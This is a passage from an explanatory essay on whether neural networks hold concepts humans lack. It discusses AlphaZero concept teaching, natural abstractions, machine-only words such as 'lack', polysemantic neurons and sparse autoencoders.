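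Grue looks artificial because its definition includes a date. Goodman replied that someone who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen", so for that person green is the concept whose definition includes a date. How natural a concept looks, including a network's, depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move rather than whether it is black, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the two.

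A definition also has to be short. Without a limit on length, every concept would be definable, because an investigator could list the members of any finite class of inputs. A useful definition must be shorter than that list and must classify inputs that aren't on it. No one can say exactly how short it must be, and the answer changes as languages acquire words such as "doomscrolling", which once took a sentence to explain.

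People learn many concepts without a definition. Most of us can recognise a friend's handwriting on an envelope we have never seen, but would struggle to write down the rule. Researchers can test whether people can learn a network's concepts this way, and the most thorough attempt so far has been in chess.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and proposes moves, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the network that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and test for one by checking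 whether another player can learn it and use it to solve a task.

The researchers needed a way to find candidate concepts without specifying them in advance. AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play, along with lines it considered and rejected. If a concept motivates the preferred line, it should be more strongly present there. So for each candidate they looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that the weighted sum v · z of the network's activation z is higher in the preferred line than in the rejected one at every step. For plans that aim to prevent something, they reversed the inequality. They also included rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later. Each extra line rules out some lists of weights that would otherwise fit, which makes v less likely to mix several concepts.

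Schut and colleagues decide where in the network to look by recording activations for positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, then counting how many independent directions each set spanned. The human games spanned 7,857 directions at layer 19 and 6,544 at layer 23, while AlphaZero's spanned 8,269 and 6,771. The raw positions didn't show the same gap, with 730 directions for the human games and 728 for AlphaZero's. The researchers took this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't, and they searched those two layers. They also restricted the search to positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart in playing strength, chose different moves. A concept that explains such a disagreement probably emerged late in training.

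The candidates then had to pass two filters, the first of which was teachability. For each candidate, Schut and colleagues collected positions, called prototypes, in which the same inequalities held. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than a fifth of the prototypes, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. For the concepts that worked, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the earlier version to a level that self-play had taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations to reach. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

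The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions in the network's activations for human games, and again from those for AlphaZero's games. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, however many directions were used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, so fewer than two in a hundred survived both filters. The novelty score only shows that an idea is less visible in the network's activations for grandmasters' games, and grandmasters may know ideas that they rarely get to use.

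Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last phase and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

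| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. An average of 0.85 over 13 concepts is a total gain of 11 puzzles. If each change is a whole number of puzzles, the standard error across the concepts cannot be much below 0.32. The gain is probably still real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error implies.

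It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues note that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They think such experienced players are less susceptible to priming, but the study can't rule it out because no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions, as the student networks in the control condition did. One player attempted each concept, on eight puzzles in all, within a fixed amount of time. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

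One of their examples suggests what is new about the concept. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The only difference is the black pawn on h6, which leaves Black's king slightly exposed. Several moves later, White gives up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a bishop and a knight, worth six together. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be lost if the pawn were not on h6. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

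Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but their combination was new, and so was the kind of position in which AlphaZero used it. Schut and colleagues say that the concepts they found often combine known ideas in ways that go against human principles. This puts the concepts somewhere between definable and teachable. The researchers describe this one as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for longer-term goals, but they doubt that the description captures everything, and they concede that it isn't clear exactly what the concept's puzzles have in common. The concept may have no short definition. It's also possible that v doesn't represent a single concept, since a sparse vector that satisfies a set of inequalities could be a blend of several.

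### Concepts out of reach

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the same study, warn that the knowledge in such systems "may be hard to understand or learn from". Their experiment couldn't show that any of it is impossible to learn, because they tested people only on concepts that another network could learn. The 97.6 percent that they discarded are not a set of concepts beyond human reach either, since by their account many of the raw candidates were already known or applied to only one position.

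The five concepts on which the grandmasters didn't improve are better candidates for alien concepts, because a weaker network had learned them from examples. But four practice puzzles is very little teaching. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players might have gained deeper insights with unlimited time, or learned more by trying their own moves against AlphaZero and seeing its replies.

Failing to teach a concept is generally weak evidence that nobody can learn it, because a better teacher or explanation may succeed, and no experiment can try every way of teaching it. It would be stronger evidence if experts with ample time, examples and computers repeatedly failed to learn to predict a feature that the network demonstrably uses and that sorts new cases consistently. No study has shown this.

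A dog can't learn what a prime number is, and it would be surprising if human minds had no limits of their own. This analogy makes it plausible that some concepts are beyond people, but it gives no reason to think that any current network has one. People can also get around some of their limits in ways dogs can't. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a fifty-digit number is prime, but a person who understands the definition can check with a computer.

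Adversarial examples are another candidate. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will not be able to reason about them, and points to cases where changing one meaningless word in a prompt drastically changes the response. But these cases don't show that the network is applying a concept, because interference between familiar features could produce the same effect, as the limits on superposition suggest.

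### The case for convergence

Researchers disagree about how much alien content to expect. The main reason to expect little is John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. It is the idea that the world makes a few summaries much more useful than the rest, so very different kinds of learners should converge on roughly the same concepts. For example, someone predicting what a chair will do needs to know its position, shape and weight, but can ignore the motion of its atoms, because almost none of that detail affects anything across the room.

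Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make part of this precise in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents that assign the same probabilities to everything they can observe but explain the observations with different hidden variables, called latents. They prove that if one agent's latent meets two conditions, it is guaranteed to be a function of the other agent's latent. Anyone who knows the other agent's latent could then, in principle, work out the first agent's.

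For two long series of tosses of the same bent coin, the latent is the coin's bias. The first condition is that, once the bias is known, one series gives no further information about the other. The second is that either series alone is enough to work out the bias, which is very nearly true for a long series. Now suppose a second agent uses some other latent, M, which also makes the two series independent once its value is known. If the bias could still take two values for a given value of M, the first series would reveal which one was correct, and so give information about the second series, which depends on the same bias. That contradicts the assumption that M makes the series independent. So each value of M goes with only one bias, and the bias is a function of M. This argument treats the conditions as exact, but Wentworth and Lorell show that the result survives small errors in them.

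The second agent could be an AI system with an internal model very different from ours. If a human concept meets the conditions, and the system's latents account for the same dependence between observations, the concept can be recovered from those latents. This is encouraging for anyone looking for a particular human concept in a network, but the result leaves a lot open.

The result assumes that the agents already agree about what they will observe. A system that predicts much better than people do doesn't satisfy this assumption, and such systems are the most likely to have concepts that people lack. The result also guarantees nothing about latents that fail its conditions, and Wentworth and Lorell show that no weaker conditions would be enough without further assumptions. A network could represent a chair in familiar terms and also use many other variables that have no human counterpart.

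Finally, a function can exist without being easy to compute. A number's prime factors are a function of the number, but nobody knows a practical way to find them if the number is large enough. A human concept could likewise be a function of a network's latents that no investigator could find.

Chess offers some evidence for convergence. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues trained probes for human chess concepts on AlphaZero's activations, and many of the probes could read the concept accurately. AlphaZero trained without human games or any reward for human-like play, so it can't have copied these concepts from people. But it learned the same game, and the rules of chess make some summaries, such as which side has more pieces, useful to almost any player. Probes find only the concepts that researchers think to look for, so AlphaZero could also have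 concepts that are not human, as Schut and colleagues later argued.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a less encouraging pattern in a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. They describe the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations". The fall in accuracy doesn't show that the content is alien. The deeper layers may store the human concepts in a form that the method could not read, or may have dropped them, perhaps because the network no longer needs them once it has used them to choose a move. To show that the deeper layers are alien, researchers would have to find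 what they represent and show that no human concept matches it.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect much more alien content. They start from the premise that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently, and suggest that even concepts that seem shared would differ on careful inspection. For example, OpenAI researchers once found a neuron that correlated with the sentiment of a text, and labelled it as sentiment. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather give it a new name, to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. They expect human and machine concepts to diverge further as systems become superhuman, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what those systems can do.

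Superhuman performance alone doesn't show that a network uses concepts people lack. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic because it is fast and accurate, but it uses no concept that a schoolchild lacks. Schut and colleagues note that superhuman performance can come from computing power, from new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, or from knowledge that people don't have.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also concede, in reply to the objection that existing words are enough, that it may be possible to describe any concept in natural language, although the description could be long and cumbersome. Their narrower claim is that people can't communicate well in long descriptions, just as it would be tiresome to discuss houses without the word "house". This is a good reason to invent words, but it doesn't show that the concepts are beyond existing language. A concept whose description isn't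 too long would be definable.

To create a new word, they add it to a language model's vocabulary, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and train only the list of numbers that represents the word. The training examples pair prompts containing the word with the desired kind of response, so the word comes to mean whatever makes the model produce those responses. In one experiment, they trained a replacement for "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 400 and 600 words". Gemma, an openly available model from Google, never met the length limits on the test prompts with the ordinary word, but met them much more often with the new one. Another new word stood for diversity. When asked to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, Gemma mostly chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including a randomly chosen target, whereas ten uniformly random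 guesses would have a 69 percent chance. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

Both experiments teach a human concept to a machine. A third goes in the other direction, from machine to human. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had Gemma score its own responses and trained a new word for "good" on the ones it scored highest. When they used the word to ask for "extremely good" responses, Gemma wrote effusive text that scored an average of 3.8 out of 5. When they asked for "extremely not good" responses with the same word, Gemma often refused, and the average score was 3.2. The difference is small, but it shows that Gemma scores rich, enthusiastic answers higher than refusals, a pattern that is easy to describe in ordinary words.

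### The word "lack"

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word on single-sentence answers, using a small version of Gemma. When they asked the model for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". This seemed wrong, but they tested it by adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. The average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma replied with little more than the ingredients and the word "Repeat". Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they have similar effects on machines but seem to people to be unrelated. A blog post about the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, introduces it with the question of how people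 will learn about the "alien concepts" that models derive from data.

By the criteria above, "lack" doesn't show an alien concept. The researchers chose the category, single-sentence answers, and produced the training examples by asking another model for such answers. The new word closed 98 percent of the gap between the model's usual sentence count and that of the training examples. "Lack" closed about 65 percent, so it groups a different and looser set of responses. The ordinary word "statement" closed 86 percent. A paragraph of plain English, which another model wrote by summarising Gemma's descriptions of the new word, also closed 98 percent. That paragraph begins with a request for "a single, complete sentence". The concept is familiar and easy to define, though it is odd which English words trigger it.

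The origin of "lack" also has a fairly mundane explanation. When Gemma produced the word, its output described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", then listed synonyms such as "no", "absence" and "void". So "lack" appeared in its usual sense, and a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing. This may be why the effect carries over to Gemini, although two Google models could share other associations too. The oddness of the request can't by itself explain the short answers, since "record", another supposed synonym, didn't change the length of the responses.

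The other machine-only synonyms raise a different doubt. Training has to start a new word from an existing one, and Hewitt and colleagues started some of their words from "accurate" and others from "single". Gemma's synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical" for the word trained on short answers, and "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" for the word trained to make it use "like" as often as possible. These look like traces of the starting points. The synonyms in the second set closed at most 5 percent of the gap, although the new word itself closed all of it. A list of synonyms can therefore reflect a word's starting point more than what the word now does.

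The blog post makes the best case that "lack" captures something English misses. If one asks Gemma in plain words for a single-sentence answer, the reply doesn't have the clipped tone that "lack" and the new word produce, so "lack" is the better description in that respect. But "terse" describes the tone, and a request for a terse, single-sentence answer would be a fairer comparison. The post also acknowledges that nobody has yet characterised when models can describe what they have learned. That matters more for concepts that nobody chose in advance, because researchers would have no known answer to check the description against.

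Hewitt and colleagues trained one word on a category that people don't ordinarily use. They called a response "likely" if Gemini assigns it a noticeably higher average probability than a reference response. Gemma succeeded on 28 percent of test questions when given five examples in the prompt, and on 67 percent with the trained word. It probably learned partly to be brief, since short answers are often likely, but when asked for answers that were both likely and full of numbers, it kept them short only 4 percent of the time. The category can be defined in one sentence, and anyone with access to Gemini's probabilities can check whether a response belongs to it, but no one could tell just by reading the response.

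## The inference from polysemantic neurons to alien thought

In one image network, a single neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If each neuron stands for one thing, the network seems to have a concept that takes in cats and cars, and people have no such concept. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A neuron is the unit in which a network represents things.
2. Everything that strongly excites a neuron therefore falls under one concept.
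3. For some neurons, no human concept covers everything that excites them.
4. So the network has concepts that humans lack.

The inference from polysemantic neurons to alien thought is logically valid, but it assumes that each neuron stands for one concept. That assumption is false when concepts are in superposition, and even when they are only represented in a rotated basis.

### Why one neuron need not mean one concept

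*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls individual neurons "the atomic level of representation" and asks how far single neurons code for distinct properties. Neurons are atomic in the sense that an activation is just a list of neuron values, but written English is made of letters in the same way, and nobody asks which concept the letter "e" stands for. In the pentagon of five subjects, rotating the arrangement changed which subjects each neuron responded to but left every reading the same. A grouping that depends on an arbitrary rotation can't be one of the network's concepts.

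Early evidence for this came from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which examined the common practice of labelling a neuron by the images that excite it most. Write φ(x) for a layer's activation on image x, and e_i for the list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The usual method is to select the images with the highest φ(x) · e_i, which is the value of neuron i. Szegedy and colleagues replaced e_i with a random direction v and selected the images with the highest φ(x) · v. They tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits and on AlexNet, which classifies photographs, using images from outside the training data.

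The random directions produced sets of images that looked as coherent as those for single neurons. In the digit network, one neuron seemed to respond to a round stroke at the bottom of the digit, and one random direction seemed to respond to a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information about meaning lies in the layer's whole space of activations rather than in its individual units.

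This evidence was informal. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), judged the similarity of the images by eye, and they acknowledged that looking at the top images does not explain how the network behaves on other inputs. Coherent sets of top images are also easy to find, because images that lie far out in the same direction tend to resemble each other. They captioned one neuron "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", although its top images were almost all 2s. Later work found that neurons do have some advantage over random directions. David Bau and colleagues, in *Network Dissection* (2017), compared the units of image networks with a large set of labelled visual concepts, and found fewer matches after they applied a random rotation to a layer. So a neuron is sometimes a good place to look for a concept, but a label based only on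 its top images is weak evidence of what the network represents, whether the label sounds ordinary or strange.

The Effective Altruism Forum explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* considers whether a neuron that responds to both cats and cars might be detecting a property they share, such as "sleekness". A sleekness neuron should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but when researchers generated many images that strongly excite neurons of this kind, they got only cats and cars. This test doesn't require anyone to guess the shared property, because other things that have it should appear among the images. If nothing else appears, then "cats or cars" describes the set completely, so the concept would be definable and not alien, even if the network did have it.

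A network with a neuron that responds to both cats and cars probably doesn't have a single concept that combines them. If it labels one photograph "tabby" and another "convertible", some of its other neurons must distinguish them. Two features can even share one neuron and remain distinct, as when the network stores them with opposite signs. A network could merge cats and cars if its training never required it to tell them apart. Researchers can check for this, because all the later layers would then treat the two alike.

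Some neurons mix familiar quantities because the calculation requires it. Suppose a network has to estimate the cost of an order from the price x of an item and the quantity y. A layer can take weighted sums and apply a ReLU, but it can't multiply two of its inputs directly. It can use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and approximate each square with a few ReLU neurons. Some of these neurons will respond to the sum of price and quantity. An investigator who tries expensive items, then large orders, will find that both excite the same neuron and may call it polysemantic. The sum of a price and a quantity is an odd thing to track, and there is no everyday word for it, but anyone can understand it. Superposition plays no part here, because the network has only two quantities to represent.

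Replacing "neuron" with "direction" doesn't fix the argument. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* points out that if a network has more features than neurons, some feature directions must overlap and so be polysemantic too. A direction may not even have a fixed meaning. The paper found that scaling the activations of one layer in an image network, without changing their direction, could change the network's label for a picture from "cougar" to "fire screen".

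None of this shows that networks have no alien concepts. Polysemantic neurons are about equally likely in a network that mixes only familiar features and in one that mixes familiar features with alien ones, so finding them should hardly change anyone's estimate of how many alien concepts a network has. They do make alien concepts harder to find. If a neuron responds to recipes, French and a third thing that nobody can describe, the third thing is easy to dismiss as noise. A neuron that responded cleanly and reliably to a class of inputs that nobody could define would be better evidence of an alien concept than any number of neurons that respond to both cats and cars.

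The features that researchers recover by undoing the mixture could also provide better evidence. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) says that these features appear highly interpretable and capture much of the original information. This is what we would expect if most of the content were familiar, but the information they don't capture may be unfamiliar.

### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2

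In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to try to explain all 307,200 neurons of the older GPT-2 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what each neuron responds to, then used it to simulate the neuron's activations. The explanation's score measured how closely the simulated activations matched the real ones. For example, if a neuron responds only to cooking instructions and the explanation is "words about food", the simulated neuron will also respond to a restaurant review, which lowers the score.

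The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activations for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, which it took to mean that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's strongest responses. It said most of these neurons were not very interesting.

OpenAI suggested two reasons why a neuron might have no short explanation. It could be highly polysemantic, or it could represent a single concept that humans don't understand or have no words for. The first is an unfamiliar encoding and the second is alien content. The scores alone can't distinguish them, because GPT-4 would lack a good short description in either case.

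Low scores also result from poor explanations. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did, and more capable models wrote explanations that scored higher on average. Scores also improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanations. Bills and colleagues report that team members noticed the explanations were too broad and found neurons that respond to similes and to breaks in a pattern. A better explainer could therefore describe some of the 98 percent of neurons that lack a good explanation, so that figure does not measure how many neurons are polysemantic or represent alien concepts.

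One result favours the encoding explanation. OpenAI found that training models with different activation functions improved the scores. The activation function, σ in the formula for a layer, affects how strongly features tend to line up with neurons. There is no obvious reason why changing it would make a model's concepts more human, so at least some of the low scores probably came from how the model stored its features. This isn't conclusive, because a model with a different activation function may also learn somewhat different concepts.

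Even a perfect score would not show which concept a neuron represents. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be adding one to a count of sentences. A neuron with either function would respond to exactly the same inputs, just as "has a heart" and "has kidneys" apply to the same animals. Only its effects on the rest of the network would show which function it had.

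The Independent's *ChatGPT creators try to use artificial intelligence to explain itself* gave the possibility of unknown concepts much more prominence. A line under the headline said that the chatbot might be using concepts that humans have no names for or understanding of. The article later said that it may be impossible to describe the system in normal language because it may be using concepts "that humans cannot name". It quoted OpenAI's sentence giving both possibilities, but its own summary omitted polysemanticity. The summary also applied the claim to a "chatbot", which most readers would take to mean ChatGPT, although the study had examined neurons in GPT-2, not ChatGPT.

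Another popular account, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, explains the same strangeness differently. It calls the neurons deep in a network "much weirder" than detectors for things like dogs, and gives the example of a neuron for cat faces and car fronts. It describes researchers trying to work out what conceptual system could make neurons behave like this, and then explains superposition, in which neurons look weird because they have to store too many concepts, and the concepts themselves can be ordinary.

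Technical writing can be too confident in the other direction. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) attributes the failure to find succinct explanations of most single neurons to polysemanticity, without allowing for the other causes that OpenAI listed. *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity*, a 2026 conference abstract, is more careful. It reports that researchers observe polysemantic neurons in most deep networks, but presents superposition as a hypothesis about their origin.

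The mixtures may also carry information of their own. Gong, Lai and colleagues report in *Signal in the Noise* that polysemantic structure transfers between models with different architectures and training. They interpret this as a sign of stable associations that people don't fully understand. The transfer would be surprising if the mixing were purely accidental. But similar training text could lead different models to combine the same familiar features, so the transfer doesn't show that any of the features are alien.

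### Distributed storage and ordinary beliefs

Philosophers were arguing about distributed storage when networks had only a few dozen units. This was part of a debate about connectionism, the view that the mind works like a network of simple connected units. Millière and Buckner note that today's networks have revived many of that debate's questions.

In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), Paul Smolensky argued that the units of a connectionist network stand for something finer than the concepts people consciously use, at what he called the subconceptual level. A familiar concept is then a pattern over many units, and rules stated in familiar concepts describe the network only approximately. One of his examples from those years was the representation of coffee, which could be found by subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee. This leaves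 features such as a hot liquid, a burnt smell and a brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting with a can of coffee would leave a different pattern, so the network has a family of similar patterns for coffee rather than a single symbol. But the features in these patterns are all easy to describe, so a representation can be subconceptual in Smolensky's sense without being alien.

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew a much more radical conclusion in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). In everyday explanations, beliefs are separate states that have content and can each cause actions on their own. Suppose Alice had two reasons to go to her office: to read her e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. Only one of them may have made her go, and it makes sense to ask which.

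Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit to judge whether 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", were true or false. Every judgement drew on weights throughout the network. They argued that no separate part of the network could therefore be the belief that dogs have fur, and that it made no sense to ask which stored proposition had caused a given answer. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more. Its weights were different, and they could find nothing common to the two networks that might count as a shared belief. They called the class of networks that store "dogs have fur" a "chaotically disjunctive set". They concluded that if the mind works like this, people don't have beliefs in the ordinary sense.

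This argument resembles the one from polysemantic neurons, because both start from the failure to find familiar meaning in individual components. Ramsey, Stich and Garon inferred only that familiar states were missing. Anyone who infers alien concepts also concludes that unfamiliar states have taken their place, which requires more evidence.

The philosopher Andy Clark replied that networks can be alike at a higher level of description even if their weights differ. He pointed to NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. Copies trained from different random starting weights ended up with different weights, but when researchers grouped the activations by similarity, they found that each copy separated vowels from consonants and subdivided them in much the same way.

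Smolensky replied in *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology* (1995) by looking for a property of the weights that could count as a belief. The simplest case is a network without hidden units. Let p be the list of inputs that stands for "dogs have fur", and w the list of weights. The network judges the proposition true if w · p is above a threshold, say 1. For p = (1, 1, 0), the weights (0.9, 0.2, −0.5) give 1.1 and the weights (−0.3, 1.6, 0.8) give 1.3. The two lists of weights look unrelated, but both networks accept the proposition because they satisfy the same inequality. The weights that satisfy it are all the points on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible weights, so the set of networks that accept the proposition isn't chaotic.

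These replies don't fully restore ordinary beliefs. Two networks can satisfy the same inequality without either having a separate part whose removal would delete only the belief about dogs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had also argued that activation patterns can't be beliefs, because they come and go while beliefs last. This matters less for concepts, since a network only has to represent a concept while using it in a calculation. The replies do show that a concept can be absent from every individual weight and neuron and still be present in the network.

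### When a single concept looks like a mixture

Just as an investigator can mistake a mixture of familiar concepts for an alien one, they can mistake a single unfamiliar concept for a mixture of familiar ones. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, gave an example in a comment on a forum post about the difference between polysemanticity and superposition. Suppose a direction in a model tracks the estimated entropy of a physical system, and the researcher studying it doesn't know much thermodynamics. The direction seems to activate more when the system is warmer, but it also activates more when two separate gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it must be polysemantic.

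Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in, given what one can observe about it. Heating a gas allows its molecules to share energy in more ways, and mixing two gases gives the molecules of each more places to be. Both raise the same quantity. For n moles of a simple gas such as helium, the change in entropy is

ΔS = nR (1.5 ln(T₂/T₁) + ln(V₂/V₁))

where T is the temperature, V the volume, and R a constant of 8.314 joules per kelvin per mole. When two gases mix, one can apply the formula to each separately, because each spreads through the whole container. The formula predicts how the direction should respond in new cases, and the predictions differ from those for a mixture of "warm" and "mixing".

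| Event | A mixture of "warm" and "mixing" | Change in entropy (joules per kelvin) |
|---|---|---|
| Two moles of helium warm from 300 to 600 kelvin at constant volume | Rises | 17.3 |
| One mole of helium and one of neon, in equal chambers at the same temperature, mix | Rises | 11.5 |
| Two moles of helium spread into an empty chamber of equal size | No change | 11.5 |
| A piston slowly compresses two moles of helium in an insulated cylinder | Rises, because the gas gets warmer | 0 |

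A physicist could use the last two rows to settle whether the direction tracks entropy. It does if the reading rises when helium spreads into an empty chamber and stays the same during the compression. Given the same results, the researcher who has never heard of entropy might just add "expansion" to the list of things the direction responds to and record the compression as an exception. The sleekness test has the same weakness when an investigator has only a set of examples, because someone without the concept may not recognise what the examples share.

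This has already happened with a familiar concept, when automatically generated labels missed that some features tracked the number of characters in a line. Researchers knew the model had to count, so they could test for it directly.

Other tests don't require the investigator to have the concept. One could patch the direction's value from a case of mixing into a case of heating where the value should be the same. If later layers use the direction as a single quantity, the predictions that depend on it should not change. If the direction mixes two features, the other neurons that help to distinguish them will usually still indicate heating, and this mismatch may change how later layers behave. Finding separate directions for warmth and mixing elsewhere in the network would not settle the question, because a model that computes entropy may well represent both.

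Physicists have had the concept of entropy since the nineteenth century, so it is not alien. The researcher in Bushnaq's example could show the results to a physicist and learn what the direction tracks. If the direction tracked a concept that no human had, there would be nobody to ask, and the patching experiment could show at most that the network treats the cases as the same.

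## Recovering the features and comparing them across networks

The tests on the entropy direction began with a direction that had already been identified, but in a large language model, researchers have to estimate the directions from recorded activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder. If most of the directions it finds make sense to people, then the neurons seemed strange largely because of how the network encodes its features. Researchers also compare networks with each other, because a feature that several networks learn separately is less likely to be an accident of one network's training. The standard similarity scores are poor evidence of whether networks share features, because the scores fall when two networks store the same features differently.

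### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, its dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to a commercial language model, each dictionary entry i has a direction d_i and a detector, which consists of a list of weights e_i and a number b_i. Given an activation x, the encoder computes how active each entry is:

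f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the entries, starting from a fixed list of numbers c:

x′ = c + Σ f_i d_i

Training adjusts the directions and detectors to minimise the average, over many activations, of

|x − x′|² + λ Σ f_i |d_i|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises every active entry, so the autoencoder does best when it reconstructs each activation from few entries, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term includes the length |d_i| because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the directions very long and the f_i tiny. Nothing in the training specifies what the entries should stand for. Researchers usually call them features, but "entry" is the safer word because it is disputed whether an entry matches a property that the network represents.

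The pentagon of five subjects in two neurons shows why penalising active entries can help to find features. Suppose one dictionary has four entries of length 1, pointing both ways along each neuron's axis. It can rebuild every activation exactly, but it needs two entries for a recipe, which the model stores at (0.37, 1.14), so the penalty is about 1.5λ. A dictionary with one entry per subject rebuilds the recipe with a single entry, and the penalty is 1.20λ, where 1.20 is the length of the recipe direction. If each text is about one of the five subjects, the penalty averages 1.52λ for the first dictionary and 1.20λ for the second. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the dictionary of subjects.

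The sparsity penalty also makes the values of active entries too low. If an entry of length 1 should have the value v, the loss (v − f)² + λf is smallest at f = v − λ/2, so the autoencoder understates every active entry by λ/2. Templeton and colleagues believe this shrinkage significantly harms the method. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty, keeps the k most active entries for each input and sets the rest to zero.

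### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic researchers led by Trenton Bricken showed in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that this worked on a small one-layer language model. Their dictionary had entries that responded to Arabic script and to DNA sequences, and most entries did not resemble any single neuron. A one-layer model learns little about the world, so the entries were shallow. One predicted biology nouns after the word "the" in a text about biology. It was also unclear whether the method would work on a model large enough to be useful.

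Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead | Entries in use | Entries for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
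| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

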